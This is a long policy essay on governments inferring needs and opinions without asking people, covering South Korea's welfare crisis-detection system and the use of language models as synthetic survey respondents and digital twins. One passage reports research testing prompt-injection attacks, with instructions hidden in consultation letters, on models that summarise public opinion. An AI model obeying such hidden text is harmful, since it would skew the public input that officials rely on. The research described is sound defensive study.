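In February 2014 a mother and her two adult daughters died by suicide in Songpa, a district of Seoul. The mother had a work injury, the elder daughter had diabetes and high blood pressure, and the younger earned little from drawing comics. They left money for their last rent and bills, with a letter of apology. Anti-poverty groups still hold a memorial every year. The title of their latest announcement, *송파 세 모녀 12주기 추모제 “가난은 죄송한 일이 아닙니다” 개최* (2026), includes the words "poverty is nothing to be sorry for".

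The family had never applied for benefits. That December parliament passed three welfare laws, one of which lets the government search digital records for people who qualify for help. The system began with 23 kinds of information, and the ministry added more after almost every widely reported death, according to *복지 전달체계 혁신을 위한 대안적 고찰* (함, 이 and colleagues, 2023), a study for the state research institute KIHASA.

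### From an unpaid bill to a visit

The ministry now uses 47 kinds of information from 21 institutions, according to *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (Park, 2026). The table gives some examples.

| Kind of trouble | Records | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Power, water or gas cut off; unpaid electricity bills | Utility companies |
| Health | Unpaid health insurance; heavy medical costs | National health insurer |
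| Housing | Unpaid rent in public housing; unpaid apartment fees | Housing corporations, building managers |
| Work and money | Job loss without unemployment benefit; closed businesses; overdue debts | Labour ministry, tax service, credit agency |
| Personal crises | Death of the head of the household; crime; emergency treatment after self-harm | Interior ministry, police, emergency centres |

South Koreans have a resident registration number, so linking their records should need little of the statistical matching that Britain relies on. It is harder to decide which records point to a household in need, since a late electricity bill alone is weak evidence of a crisis. A model picks out the people most likely to be in trouble. KIHASA's researchers call it a statistical model, while the agency that runs the system calls it AI.

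The ministry then sends each local office a list of names, in five rounds this year. *금융 위기가구 등 복지사각지대 찾는다* (조, 2026) reported that the fourth round covered 160,000 people over eight weeks, and that local welfare teams had to judge whether each household was really in crisis. Officials usually start with a letter and a phone call. If nobody answers, they visit, leave a note on the door, come back and may ask the building manager. When they find someone in need, they help with a benefits application or look for a charity.

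A related system searches for children at risk. *Gov't helps at-risk children via 'big data'* (Lee, 2018) describes a 17-year-old boy whom an official found living in a Seoul motel. He and his father had been there for months, in a room of less than 3.3 square metres filled with rubbish and dirty laundry. The official helped them apply, and the boy now gets 245,000 won ($223) a month towards housing. Records may have prompted the visit, but the official had to go there to see how the two were living.

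### What happened to the people flagged

The ministry's figures for 2025, which Park reports, give these results:

| Result | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit or service | 298,000 | 22% |
| Private help only | 579,000 | 42% |
| No help | About 490,000 | 36% |
| All people flagged | 1.37 million | 100% |

The ministry prefers to combine the first two rows into a "support rate", which rose from 16.0% in 2015 to 63.9% in 2025. In October 2026 the agency that runs the system won an award for its use of AI, according to 이데일리's *AI로 복지서비스 지원율 3배 높였다…한국사회보장정보원 공공혁신 수상* (2026), which also cites the rising support rate. But about two-thirds of the people helped in 2025 got help only from private sources.

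The longer record is worse. Since 2015 the system has flagged 9.45 million people, and only 1.4% of them received emergency welfare, as 서울신문's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026) reports. Fewer than half got any service at all, public or private. (The total probably counts some people several times, because the system can flag the same person in more than one round.)

If the flags of 2025 were spread evenly, each of South Korea's roughly 3,500 neighbourhood and township offices would have received about 390. In December 2022, 함 and colleagues interviewed 16 welfare officials, some from offices where one person handled the whole list alongside other duties. At the 2025 rate, that person would get about three new names every two working days. A single household that doesn't respond can take days of repeated visits, though the work might be manageable if everyone answered the phone. Guidelines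 call for officials to visit in pairs, but there is often no second person to send. Several officials said the job tends to go to new recruits, who know least about the benefits they are supposed to offer.

### What a low yield shows

One of the officials thought that well over half of the flags were empty. That estimate and the 22% who got a public benefit don't establish that the model is bad at finding people in need. A woman with a serious illness and large debts may be the person the system should find, but get nothing because she owns a flat. Officials described tracking people down with great effort and having only a bag of rice to give them.

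A high yield would be just as hard to interpret. 함 and colleagues found that offices tend to close a case once they have arranged any one service, whether or not it solves the problem. In 2021 the city of Sejong selected 9,905 households and gave at most 581 of them (about 6%) livelihood, housing or emergency payments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sejong-si Utilizes Big Data to Build Welfare Safety Net*. By 2025 Sejong had the highest support rate in the country, at 94.8%. The software is very unlikely to have improved that much in four years, and much of the difference probably comes from counting private help as support.

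To judge the model, the ministry would need to know what share of unflagged people qualify for a public benefit they aren't getting. A yield of 22% would be excellent if that share were 2%, but if it were 15%, the ministry could skip much of the work of linking 47 kinds of data. Visiting a random sample of unflagged households would give an estimate at fairly low cost. It would also give some idea of how many people in crisis the search misses, which the number of flags can't show.

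The search probably misses some households in need. The Songpa family set aside the money for their last rent and bills, so a search for unpaid bills might not have found them.

### The family in Suwon

In August 2022 another mother and her two daughters died in an apparent suicide, this time in Suwon, south of Seoul. The mother, in her sixties, had ovarian cancer, and the elder daughter had a rare disease. They were in debt and had never applied for benefits. By then the detection system had been running for almost seven years. The family had fallen behind on its health insurance payments, one of the system's oldest warning signs.

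But the family did not live at its registered address. The ministry sends names to the office where people are registered, so an official visiting that address would not find them. The office in Suwon could have sent someone to the family's home, but had no reason to look for them because they weren't registered there. The problem was the registered address rather than a missed link, so an official could be sent to the wrong home even if the software matched every unpaid bill to the right person.

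Debtors are especially likely to be missing from their registered address, since some move without registering so that creditors can't find them. The interviews suggest that an official who visits in such a case finds a stranger at the address, or nobody. She has no power to force entry and little access to other personal data. She has to decide when to stop looking, knowing that people will ask afterwards whether anyone visited.

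The application rules made matters worse because, at the time, people could apply for many benefits only at the office where they were registered. 함 and colleagues recommend letting people apply at any office in the country, which would help a family in hiding more than another data feed would.

### More data and automated calls

The government responded mainly by collecting more data. A November 2022 plan added information on severe illness and medical costs, though it also promised to gradually relax the criteria for livelihood benefits (Asia Business Daily's *No More "Se Monyeo Incident*). In October 2023, a decree raised the number of data types from 39 to 44 and extended the search to people with overdue debts of up to 20 million won, twice the previous limit (Asia Business Daily's *Preventing the Tragedy of Three Women*).

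Other measures dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in Suwon. The ministry promised to locate missing people faster, and new guidelines let officials call on the police or fire service to open a door in an emergency. But in June 2026 about 3,000 cases from earlier in the year were still unresolved, some because officials couldn't find the person, and the ministry planned home visits.

In 2024 the ministry also began to automate the first phone call. A voice program calls people on the list, asks set questions about things like health and money, and passes the answers to the local office, where an official decides whom to follow up. This should save officials many calls to people who just forgot a bill. It is less useful for people in the deepest trouble. Unpaid phone bills have been among the warning signs since 2021, and someone whose phone has been cut off can't answer. Others will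 hang up on a recorded voice. Officials should therefore treat an unanswered call as a reason to visit, though these visits would reduce the time the program saves.

The list of data keeps growing. In July 2026 the ministry planned to add data on victims of illegal lenders, people whose debt settlements had collapsed and households with unusual water use (신, 2026, *복지부, 위기가구 발굴 확대…'불법사금융 피해자·취약채무자' 구제*). Seok Jae-eun, a professor of social welfare at Hallym University, told the Asia Business Daily in 2023 that neighbours and tenants often know the signs, and proposed starting with cases the community had found and using big data to investigate them. Officials in the KIHASA interviews got useful tips from the residents who act as neighbourhood heads. But neighbours may not know a family that has just moved to escape its creditors.

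### Searching without consent

The ministry searches people's records without their individual consent. Some of those records are very sensitive, and a woman who goes to an emergency room after harming herself probably doesn't expect the visit to put her on a welfare list. Officials told 함 and colleagues that people who got a call often demanded to know why.

South Korea also has a consent-based system called "welfare membership", which people have been able to join since 2021. It checks members' income and assets and tells them which benefits they might get. In June 2026 the ministry was about to send its first regular notices to about 530,000 households (Lee, 2026, *South Koreans can now receive regular welfare service alerts through membership program*). This is a better way to reach people who are willing to sign up, but the families in Songpa and Suwon had never applied for anything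 and probably would not have joined.

The case for searching without consent is therefore fairly strong, mainly because mistakes do so little harm. A family in Telangana lost its rice because of a false link, whereas in South Korea the result would be an unwanted phone call, and the person who answers can correct the mistake on the spot. But this is true only while the list is used to offer help. The ministry also links income and asset records to catch people who receive benefits they aren't entitled to. If people came to suspect that a visit to offer help might lead to a fraud inquiry, those with the most to lose would stop answering the door.

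The argument also does not justify every new source of data. Each one exposes more people to the search, so the ministry should have to show that the new source finds households that the other 46 would miss.

### The duty to apply

A call can tell people about a benefit, but they usually still have to apply for it. KIHASA's *복지 분야 사각지대와 부정수급에 대한 복지서비스 공급자의 인식 비교* (2019) asked welfare workers why people fail to claim. The workers most often blamed not knowing about the benefit, followed by complicated procedures and strict criteria, and they thought stigma mattered less. *탈신청주의를 위한 데이터 측면에서의 검토 사항* (이, 2026) summarises a later survey of people who had not claimed. Excluding those who didn't want help, their most common reason was instead that the criteria were so strict that they expected a refusal.

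Shame may be hard to measure in either kind of survey. 노 (2026), in *복지급여 자동화에 이르는 몇 가지 경로*, remembers a poor mother who said she was grateful to credit cards because they asked her nothing. She had grown tired of explaining her situation to relatives, friends and the local welfare office. A visit from an official with more questions may not be a relief to someone like her.

Two other cases in the KIHASA study show that people can be realistic in expecting a refusal. Officials had denied basic benefits to a North Korean refugee, who died with her young son in Seoul in 2019, because they could not confirm her divorce. She was already receiving a childcare allowance and had visited the local office more than once. In 2022 a mother in her eighties and her son died in the Changsin-dong neighbourhood after officials had refused them because they owned their house, which dated from the 1930s. Both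 families had already asked for help, and better detection would have left them facing the same rules. The anti-poverty groups behind the Songpa memorial have this in mind when they ask for reform of the criteria instead of more AI.

In August 2025 South Korea's president called the requirement to apply "very cruel" and proposed automatic payments. 이 recommends starting with benefits that depend only on a birth or a birthday, such as child allowances, and leaving livelihood benefits until last. Livelihood benefits depend on current income, and the files are often out of date. The tax service updates its figures on business income each November, and the welfare system collects them twice a year, so a shopkeeper who has lost all her customers could look solvent for more than a year. The files also don't reliably show money from relatives, so somebody would still have to ask her about her finances.

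The ministry is trying to give officials more to offer. From 2027, officials are to bring a food parcel worth about 25,000 won on a first visit, and people in crisis can get 300,000 won before other support, according to 신 (2026), in *복지부, 내년 신규 정책은…청년 국민연금 지원·방학틈새돌봄 '추진'*. This should make the visits more welcome. If the ministry counts the parcel as support, the support rate will also rise towards 100%, even though the parcel won't end anyone's crisis.

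A bigger change, open for comment until 9 December 2026, would let officials apply for benefits on behalf of certain households without their consent (신 2026, *3회 이상 위기 발굴 가구 등 동의 없이 생계급여 신청*). These include people flagged at least three times as at risk of dying alone, and households at risk of suicide whose main earner has lost their income. The change could get money for food to somebody who is on a list but too ill or depressed to fill in a form. But applying is also how people normally agree to let officials look into their finances, and it gives them a chance to decline help. Officials should at least try to ask people before applying without their consent.

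## Language models in place of opinion surveys and consultations

A South Korean welfare official can check a prediction by phoning the household. A government could instead have a language model answer as the household would. The main use of such a synthetic respondent is to predict opinions and preferences, which administrative data rarely record. Its answers come from patterns in the model's training text and what officials put in the prompt.

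### Building a synthetic respondent

The simplest version starts with a short description of a person, such as a 34-year-old nurse who rents a flat in Leeds and votes Labour. A researcher gives the model this description, a survey question and the permitted answers, and asks which answer the nurse would choose. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a thousand answers, which look like an ordinary survey file.

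Researchers choose the descriptions using ordinary statistics. They can copy them from real survey respondents or draw them from census tables, so that groups such as nurses and tenants appear in the right proportions. The model uses machine learning to generate its answers, and a fixed rule can then turn each answer into a code, such as 1 for "strongly oppose". People write the question, the prompt and the rule.

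Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, instead of asking it for single answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that these percentages can match real opinion better than repeated role-play does. But percentages for separate questions don't show whether the people who oppose a road charge also oppose a bus lane.

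A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that imitates one real person. Researchers usually put the person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript into a language model's prompt, though they can also train the model further on such data. A government could try the same with linked records, which would include the person's income and family but very little about their opinions. It could also create the twin without the person's knowledge, and the person would then be unable to correct the twin's answers.

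### Matching the average and missing the spread

Researchers score synthetic respondents by asking real people the same questions. The score depends heavily on which aspects of the answers they compare. Suppose a town wants to close its main street to cars and asks 100 residents and 100 synthetic respondents to rate the plan from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Residents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
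| 1 (strongly oppose) | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 (neutral) | 4 | 80 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 (strongly support) | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The synthetic respondents' average answer exactly matches the residents' average. A mayor who saw only that average would think nobody minded much either way, when 80 of the 100 residents feel strongly. 80 of the 100 synthetic respondents would have to change their answers to reproduce the residents' answers.

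A correct total can also hide two errors that cancel out, as Hou and Wang point out. Suppose tenants make up 40% of the town and 80% of them support the plan, while 30% of homeowners do. Overall support is then 50%. If half of the synthetic respondents are tenants, and the model puts support at 70% among tenants and 30% among homeowners, the total is again 50%. The model has understated tenants' support by ten percentage points, but the total is still correct because the synthetic sample has too many tenants.

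Adding more synthetic respondents doesn't fix errors like these. If real support is 50% but the model tends to answer yes 58% of the time, a thousand synthetic answers will give about 58%, plus or minus three points. A million will narrow the margin to a tenth of a point, but the estimate will still be about eight points too high.

### The Pew study and the problem of stereotypes

On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which compared synthetic surveys made with digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

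The study's chapter on accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), also reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A government that relied on them could conclude that hardly anybody in a group disagreed with a policy, and so never hear from those who did.

Stereotyping is a likely cause. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that several models' answers relied heavily on partisan stereotypes, with much less sign that the models used other facts about the respondent accurately. The models also performed poorly on rarer groups, which is a serious weakness in a method that people often recommend for groups too small to survey. Rewording a prompt could change the results even when its content stayed the same.

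Morris and Leff of the American survey company Verasight found in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026) that synthetic samples failed to reproduce people's response patterns on both political and non-political questions. The samples' accuracy depended on the type of question as well as the topic.

Language models estimate public opinion more accurately on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that AI estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would back for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as high as 12.8 points. Newer models didn't help. Pollsters ask about presidential approval all the time, so a model's training text contains plenty of past results. But if a council wants to know whether residents would accept a new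 parking charge, pollsters may never have asked that question.

Verasight sells surveys of real people and Pew runs them, so both have an interest in finding that the cheap alternative fails. But academic researchers have found similar weaknesses. Hou and Wang describe a set of tests that used questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to measure citizenship. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, many models' responses moved towards an even split among them. This suggests that some of the apparent opinions partly reflected a bias towards whichever option came first or carried a particular letter.

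### What became of the early success

Much of the early optimism came from a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They described thousands of respondents to a long-running American election survey to a language model and asked it how each person had voted between 2012 and 2020. The answers matched people's actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

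The figure is less impressive because the descriptions included people's party loyalties. Most Americans who call themselves Republicans vote Republican, so a simple rule that predicted votes from party alone would also have scored well. A government that knew only residents' ages and addresses would have much less information to work with. Some of the election results may also have been in the model's training text.

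Later studies were less favourable. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of language models are closer to those of some demographic groups than others. The following year Bisbee and colleagues compared synthetic answers with the same American election survey, looking at relationships such as how a person's age or party relates to their view of a group. *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), an article for campaign professionals, reports that 48% of these relationships differed significantly from those in the real data, and that nearly a third of the differences pointed the opposite way. That means roughly 15% of all the relationships were reversed. The synthetic answers also varied much less than real ones, and the same prompt gave different results three months later, after the company had updated the model.

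The early result has therefore held up only in a narrow form. Models often get the general direction of American political divisions right, and sometimes the totals on well-known questions. Outside the United States, a 2025 Chilean study found that models closely matched real answers on some questions about trust, but their accuracy varied a great deal between questions and groups.

Governments often want to know whether a change would work, such as whether a friendlier letter would persuade more people to pay their tax on time. Models are fairly good at predicting which version of a text will work better, but they can overstate by how much. Hou and Wang reanalysed two public collections of experiments and compared effects estimated with GPT-4 with those measured in people. GPT-4's estimate was larger than the measured effect in 68.4% of scenario experiments and 52.9% of text-based survey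 experiments. The second figure is close to an even split, so the exaggeration depends on the kind of experiment. An official could reasonably use a model to cut ten draft letters to three, but not to forecast the extra revenue.

### A test on elections that had not happened yet

Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections, so that the model they used could not have learned the results in training. They drew 1,000 descriptions of voters for each state and used GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each voter was to vote for each party. They compared the forecasts with same-day polling averages and with the preliminary results.

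| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners correctly predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

(The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

The polls were slightly more accurate. Both methods overestimated Republican support. Without that shared bias, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and with only 14 races, a gap of that size could be partly luck. This is a respectable result for a method that used no interviews in those states.

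However, the method relied on interviews that other people had done. Verasight's team adjusted the descriptions to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on how many Americans identify with each party. Elections are also close to a best case for this kind of prediction, because party loyalty explains most votes and there are official results to adjust to, whereas no equivalent exists for opinions on a new parking charge.

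The synthetic voters got the direction of most demographic divisions right but understated their size, while Pew found that models overstated it. Both findings can be correct, since the two tests used different methods and questions, but together they make the errors hard to correct. If models always exaggerated the gap between young and old by a third, an analyst could shrink it to match, but an analyst who doesn't know whether the gap is too wide or too narrow has to survey people to find out.

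The errors were largest for young people, independents who lean towards neither party and people who didn't vote in 2024. Officials also have difficulty learning these groups' views in other ways.

### Twins of particular people

A model can predict a person's opinions more accurately when it has more information about them. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 American adults, who gave long interviews and answered surveys. The researchers had a model predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The model chose the right answer 60.4% of the time when given only demographic facts, and 72.8% of the time when given the interview and survey answers.

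People repeated their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time when the researchers asked them the same questions again. The extra information therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt's accuracy and people's own consistency. The gains were weaker for economic choices with real money at stake.

This is the best evidence for digital twins, but it doesn't show that a government could stop asking questions, because the extra accuracy came from asking each person a great many. Digital twins would make most sense for a panel of volunteers who had agreed to their use, where a model could fill in answers to questions the interviewers had no time to ask.

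Toubia and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results. They built twins from people's answers to a long questionnaire and compared the twins with the same people in a series of new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only demographic facts. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins did worse on politics than on some other subjects.

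A program can easily have a high accuracy score and a low correlation. If 75 people in 100 say yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everybody will be right 75% of the time but wrong about all 25 who disagree, and those people may be a government's reason for holding a consultation.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, ran a similar comparison with 996 Americans. It tested models with no description of the person, with demographic facts, and with those facts plus a full interview transcript. The company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, concluded that the method suits exploratory research but shouldn't replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

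The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, has been developing a general test called the Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, which mostly concerns groups rather than individuals. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), evaluators give a model the demographic details of a real group and examples of how its members answered earlier questions. The model predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and the evaluators compare its predictions with the real shares. The real answers come from the project's own surveys and discussions about AI.

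This would catch the error in the main street example, because it compares the whole spread of answers. It can also show which groups a model predicts badly. But a model that scores well on questions about AI may not score well on questions about hospital closures, and nobody has agreed how close a prediction must be before an official may rely on it. The accuracy needed surely depends on the use. A ten-point error matters little to someone choosing topics for a public meeting, but it could reverse a decision that rests on a bare majority.

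### What governments actually do

eWEEK writes that governments are increasingly turning to AI to anticipate how the public will react, but names no government that does so. There seems to be no documented case in which a government cancelled a public consultation and used synthetic respondents instead. Companies advertise this kind of product, which is not evidence that a ministry has made a decision with it.

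The clearest example of a government using synthetic respondents is Singapore's Echo, a tool that lets officials test a draft announcement before they publish it. An official pastes in the text, and several AI personas with different Singaporean profiles react to it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, built Echo and based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups. Echo can also check pictures. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* gives the example of a 2021 Covid poster that the British government withdrew within days. The poster showed women teaching children and cleaning while the only man sat on a sofa.

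In one trial, the team entered an announcement of $2 billion in extra subsidies for employers who raise low wages. The small-business owner persona complained about costs and paperwork, as employers had in earlier focus groups. The critical intellectual persona asked what would change once the three years of subsidies ended. An official can deal with the complaint about paperwork by explaining the scheme better, but that won't answer the question of what happens after the subsidies end, which concerns the policy itself.

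GovTech calls the results "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officials to use them to prepare better focus groups, not to hold fewer. This is sensible, because an objection that no real person would raise wastes only a few minutes of an official's time, and a later focus group can still find objections that the personas missed, if the agency holds one. But organising a focus group can take months, so a busy agency will be tempted to skip it if Echo's personas raise no objections. The agency should also tell people in focus groups that Echo may use their words to test announcements on subjects other than the one they came to discuss.

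More governments use AI to read people's written responses, which still involves asking them. The software ONS used for its census consultation only picked out recurring words and phrases, but newer tools use language models to do more. Consult, the British government's tool, proposes a list of themes, lets officials edit it and then sorts each response under the themes it mentions. The Scottish government used it in 2025 for a consultation on cosmetic treatments such as lip fillers.

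Using a language model to summarise consultation responses by theme can save a lot of time and leaves the original answers on file for anyone who wants to check the summary. The main risk is that the summary favours what many people say. A consultation is not a vote, and one letter from a midwife who has noticed a dangerous gap in a draft rule may be worth more than a thousand that repeat a slogan. Officials should therefore personally read the responses that fit no theme.

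Someone could also try to manipulate the summary. In a prompt-injection attack, a person hides instructions to the model inside an ordinary-looking text. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested such attacks on models that draft a statement of what a group agrees on, using opinions from a 2023 British experiment. The attacks were meant to promote one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's style of argument. A single letter with hidden instructions could be enough to influence a consultation, which campaigners have always tried to do by sending many letters.

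### The case for predicting

Defenders of synthetic respondents can fairly say that real consultations are often slow and that the people who reply are rarely typical. Even ONS's consultation on replacing the census mostly drew people who already used its statistics. A tenant with two jobs is less likely to answer a forty-page document than a landlords' association with paid staff.

Consultations are also open to abuse. In a British consultation on vaping, officials classed about three quarters of nearly 119,000 responses as coming from bots. That left roughly 30,000, which could still include responses from more convincing bots. Language models make such fraud easier because they can write each false response in different words.

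Online surveys that anyone can join have the same problem. The Pew Research Center calculated in May 2026 that a fraudster with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. Many human participants also click through without reading the questions. That August, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that such bogus respondents tend to say they voted for whoever won the last election.

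Surveys cost more as fewer people respond. The machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari writes in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) that one company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. A small town can't spend that on every decision. If the alternative is the mayor's guess about what residents think, a model may well be better.

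But most of these complaints are better arguments for random sampling than for prediction. Pew recruits its own panel offline and at random, so nobody can sign up with five accounts, and a member who used AI to answer would earn only about $22 a month. Its researchers consider such panels generally immune to bogus respondents. A random sample can also include the tenant with two jobs, if interviewers try hard enough to reach them. Random sampling is slower and more expensive than using a model, but it deals with bots and unrepresentative replies while still collecting answers from people.

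Predictions can also make estimates from a random sample more precise. Suppose a model predicts the answers of all 100,000 adults in a city and puts support for a plan at 58%. Interviewers then ask a random 1,000 of them and find that 49% support the plan, while the model had predicted 57% for the same people. A statistician therefore subtracts the eight-point error from the citywide prediction and gets 50%. This corrects the model's bias, and using the predictions helps reduce the effect of chance in who was interviewed.

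In practice the gain has been small. Hou and Wang report that, in one comparison, the full correction, as in this example, made estimates less precise than the interviews alone. A version that gave the predictions only as much weight as their accuracy justified did better, with a gain of about 14% for one question on diet. At that rate, 877 interviews combined with predictions would be as precise as 1,000 interviews alone. That saving is useful, but governments would still need to interview people.

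The thesis by Gudiño-Rosero contains a more hopeful result. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between policies, two at a time, from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models were usually more accurate than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's policies and right-wing volunteers Bolsonaro's. Adding the predictions to a random sample of the volunteers also gave a better estimate of all the volunteers' preferences than the sample alone.

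This shows that a model can learn something about people's preferences beyond their party. That might be useful because a voter who likes one of Lula's policies and three of Bolsonaro's can't express this with a single vote. But the volunteers were not a random sample of Brazilians, and the models had to learn from the volunteers' real choices.

### Evidence for a decision, or part of the decision

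A government can treat a prediction of what people want as evidence, which officials weigh with everything else they know and may ignore. It can also give the prediction a formal role, for example by counting predicted votes or by letting a synthetic consultation satisfy a legal duty to consult. Errors are easier to correct when the prediction is only evidence, because someone still has to make the decision and answer for it.

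Using predictions as evidence is fairly easy to defend. Officials already guess how people will react, usually from a few conversations and their own prejudices. They can use a model to find objections they have overlooked. Its predictions can also give them reason to doubt a belief, such as that farmers will accept a new rule on pesticides, and to go and ask farmers. Predictions about groups are enough for this, so officials don't need to build a twin of each farmer.

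Using a prediction to justify a policy in public is harder to defend. A minister who announces that 62% of synthetic respondents support her plan is claiming the authority of a poll without having held one. Opponents can't question the respondents, and they may not know how many prompts her staff tried first. Results can change with the wording of a prompt, so a government that wanted a particular answer could probably find a prompt that produced it. Any government that cites such results should at least publish the prompts, the model and every version it ran.

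Some writers want to go further and give predictions a formal role. Gudiño-Rosero takes up augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo proposed in 2018. Each citizen would have a software agent that learned her preferences and represented her on many separate issues. Supporters argue that elections force people to choose between large bundles of policies, and that few people have time to study hundreds of bills. Parties and members of parliament already act, often badly, for people who haven't told them what they think. An agent trained on a citizen's own choices might represent her better than a politician she voted against.

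Equality is another argument for using language models this way. People who vote and answer consultations are on average older and better off than those who don't. If the state could predict what non-participants wanted and count those preferences too, policy might serve them better.

The Senate test undermines this argument. The synthetic voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted, the same groups a formal role is supposed to help. The state would be adding its own errors to the count in their names. Better models may reduce the errors, but the state could measure the improvement only by asking these people what they think.

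Others object even to accurate predictions. eWEEK's article argues that in many areas of policy, legitimacy comes from giving a voice to the people a decision affects most, and that statistical accuracy is no substitute. As with a contract or an operation, correctly predicting that a citizen would agree is different from getting her agreement, even if she gets the outcome she wants. Many people also have no opinion on a planning scheme until they hear the arguments, so a model that predicts their first reaction may miss what they would decide after a meeting.

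A formal role would also make the model worth attacking. Whoever trains it, updates it or writes its prompts could change the outcome without persuading any voters, and an outsider could try the hidden instructions that Gudiño-Rosero tested. Ordinary elections are also open to fraud, but voters know whether they cast a ballot and observers can recount paper ballots, whereas it isn't clear what anyone would recount if AI agents had voted.

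Governments that start by using predictions only as evidence could come to rely on them. A department might first run a model alongside its consultations, then skip the consultations once the results have matched a few times, and finally lose the staff who knew how to run them. eWEEK's article calls this "drift". The best protection is probably a plain legal rule that answers generated by a model never satisfy a duty to consult, together with regular surveys of real people to check the model.

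A personal agent is easier to accept if the citizen stays in control of it. She could choose whether to have one, see how it proposed to vote on each issue, read its reasons and change its answer before it counted. But an agent that waits for her approval is still asking her a question, with a suggested answer filled in. If it votes whenever she doesn't respond, the government is again counting predictions, most of them probably for people who never looked at the proposed vote.

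## What asking does that inference from records does not

Governments had different reasons for dropping a question, or for thinking about it, and the people affected had very different chances to object.

| Case | No longer asked | What software does | Who bears the errors | Legal basis | How a person can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, since 1981 | The census form | Fixed rules match identity numbers; no AI | Groups the registers describe badly | Legal duty to register | Correct an address with the municipality |
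| Germany, plan for 2031 | The household sample's questions | Statistical matching; undisclosed models for education and work | Towns funded by headcount | Laws for testing; census law still a draft | Reply if the office asks about conflicting records |
| New Zealand, plan for 2030 | Most of the full census | Statistical matching; machine learning chooses addresses | Small iwi, ethnic minorities, disabled people | Bill not passed | Ask an agency to correct its file |
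| England and Wales, plan dropped in 2025 | The census form | Statistical matching and a population model | Small areas and small groups | Data-sharing law of 2017 | Fill in the 2031 form |
| United States, proposal of 2026 | Possibly legal status | Linkage by an undisclosed method | States, and residents left out | Proposed regulation | No known route for individuals |
| Telangana, from 2016 | Whether a car in the records was really the family's | Name matching, with some machine learning | Poor families | Ration-card rules; a court later ordered checks | Apply again or go to court |
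| Togo, 2020 | What applicants consumed | Machine learning on phone records | Poor people the model missed | Emergency aid programme | No appeal described |
| South Korea, since 2015 | Whether a household needs help, until an official calls | A model selects names from linked records | Households nobody finds | Welfare law of 2014 | Tell the official |
| Singapore's Echo | First reactions to a draft announcement | A language model plays personas | People whose objections it misses | Officials' internal use | Speak up in a later focus group, if there is one |

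The amount of machine learning a system uses is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Denmark uses none, and the worst errors, in Telangana, came from matching names and then applying a fixed rule about cars. How officials used the result mattered more. A census office adds a wrong record to a total, which may never affect the person concerned, but a welfare office can stop her rice because of it. South Korea's model may be no more accurate than Telangana's software, but an official there speaks to the household before the government acts on the result.

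Individual consent played almost no part in any of these cases, yet nearly every government still asked some people for information. Danes report when they move, Togo's model was trained on interviews, and New Zealand plans a yearly survey. In practice, then, governments choose which people to ask, on which subjects, and whether to ask before or after they act.

### Knowledge that only the person has

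The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in the 1920s that the person wearing a shoe knows best "that it pinches and where it pinches", though a shoemaker may be the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought most policy was too remote from ordinary people's lives for their opinions to be worth much. Dewey agreed that experts should do the research, but he thought that experts who became a class of their own would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. He valued elections partly because the debate beforehand brings those needs to light.

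The remark applies better to needs than to facts. Suppose two pensioners each use half as much gas as last winter and pay their bills on time. One has insulated her loft, while the other sits in the cold to save money. Their records look the same, and the quickest way to find out which of them needs help is to ask.

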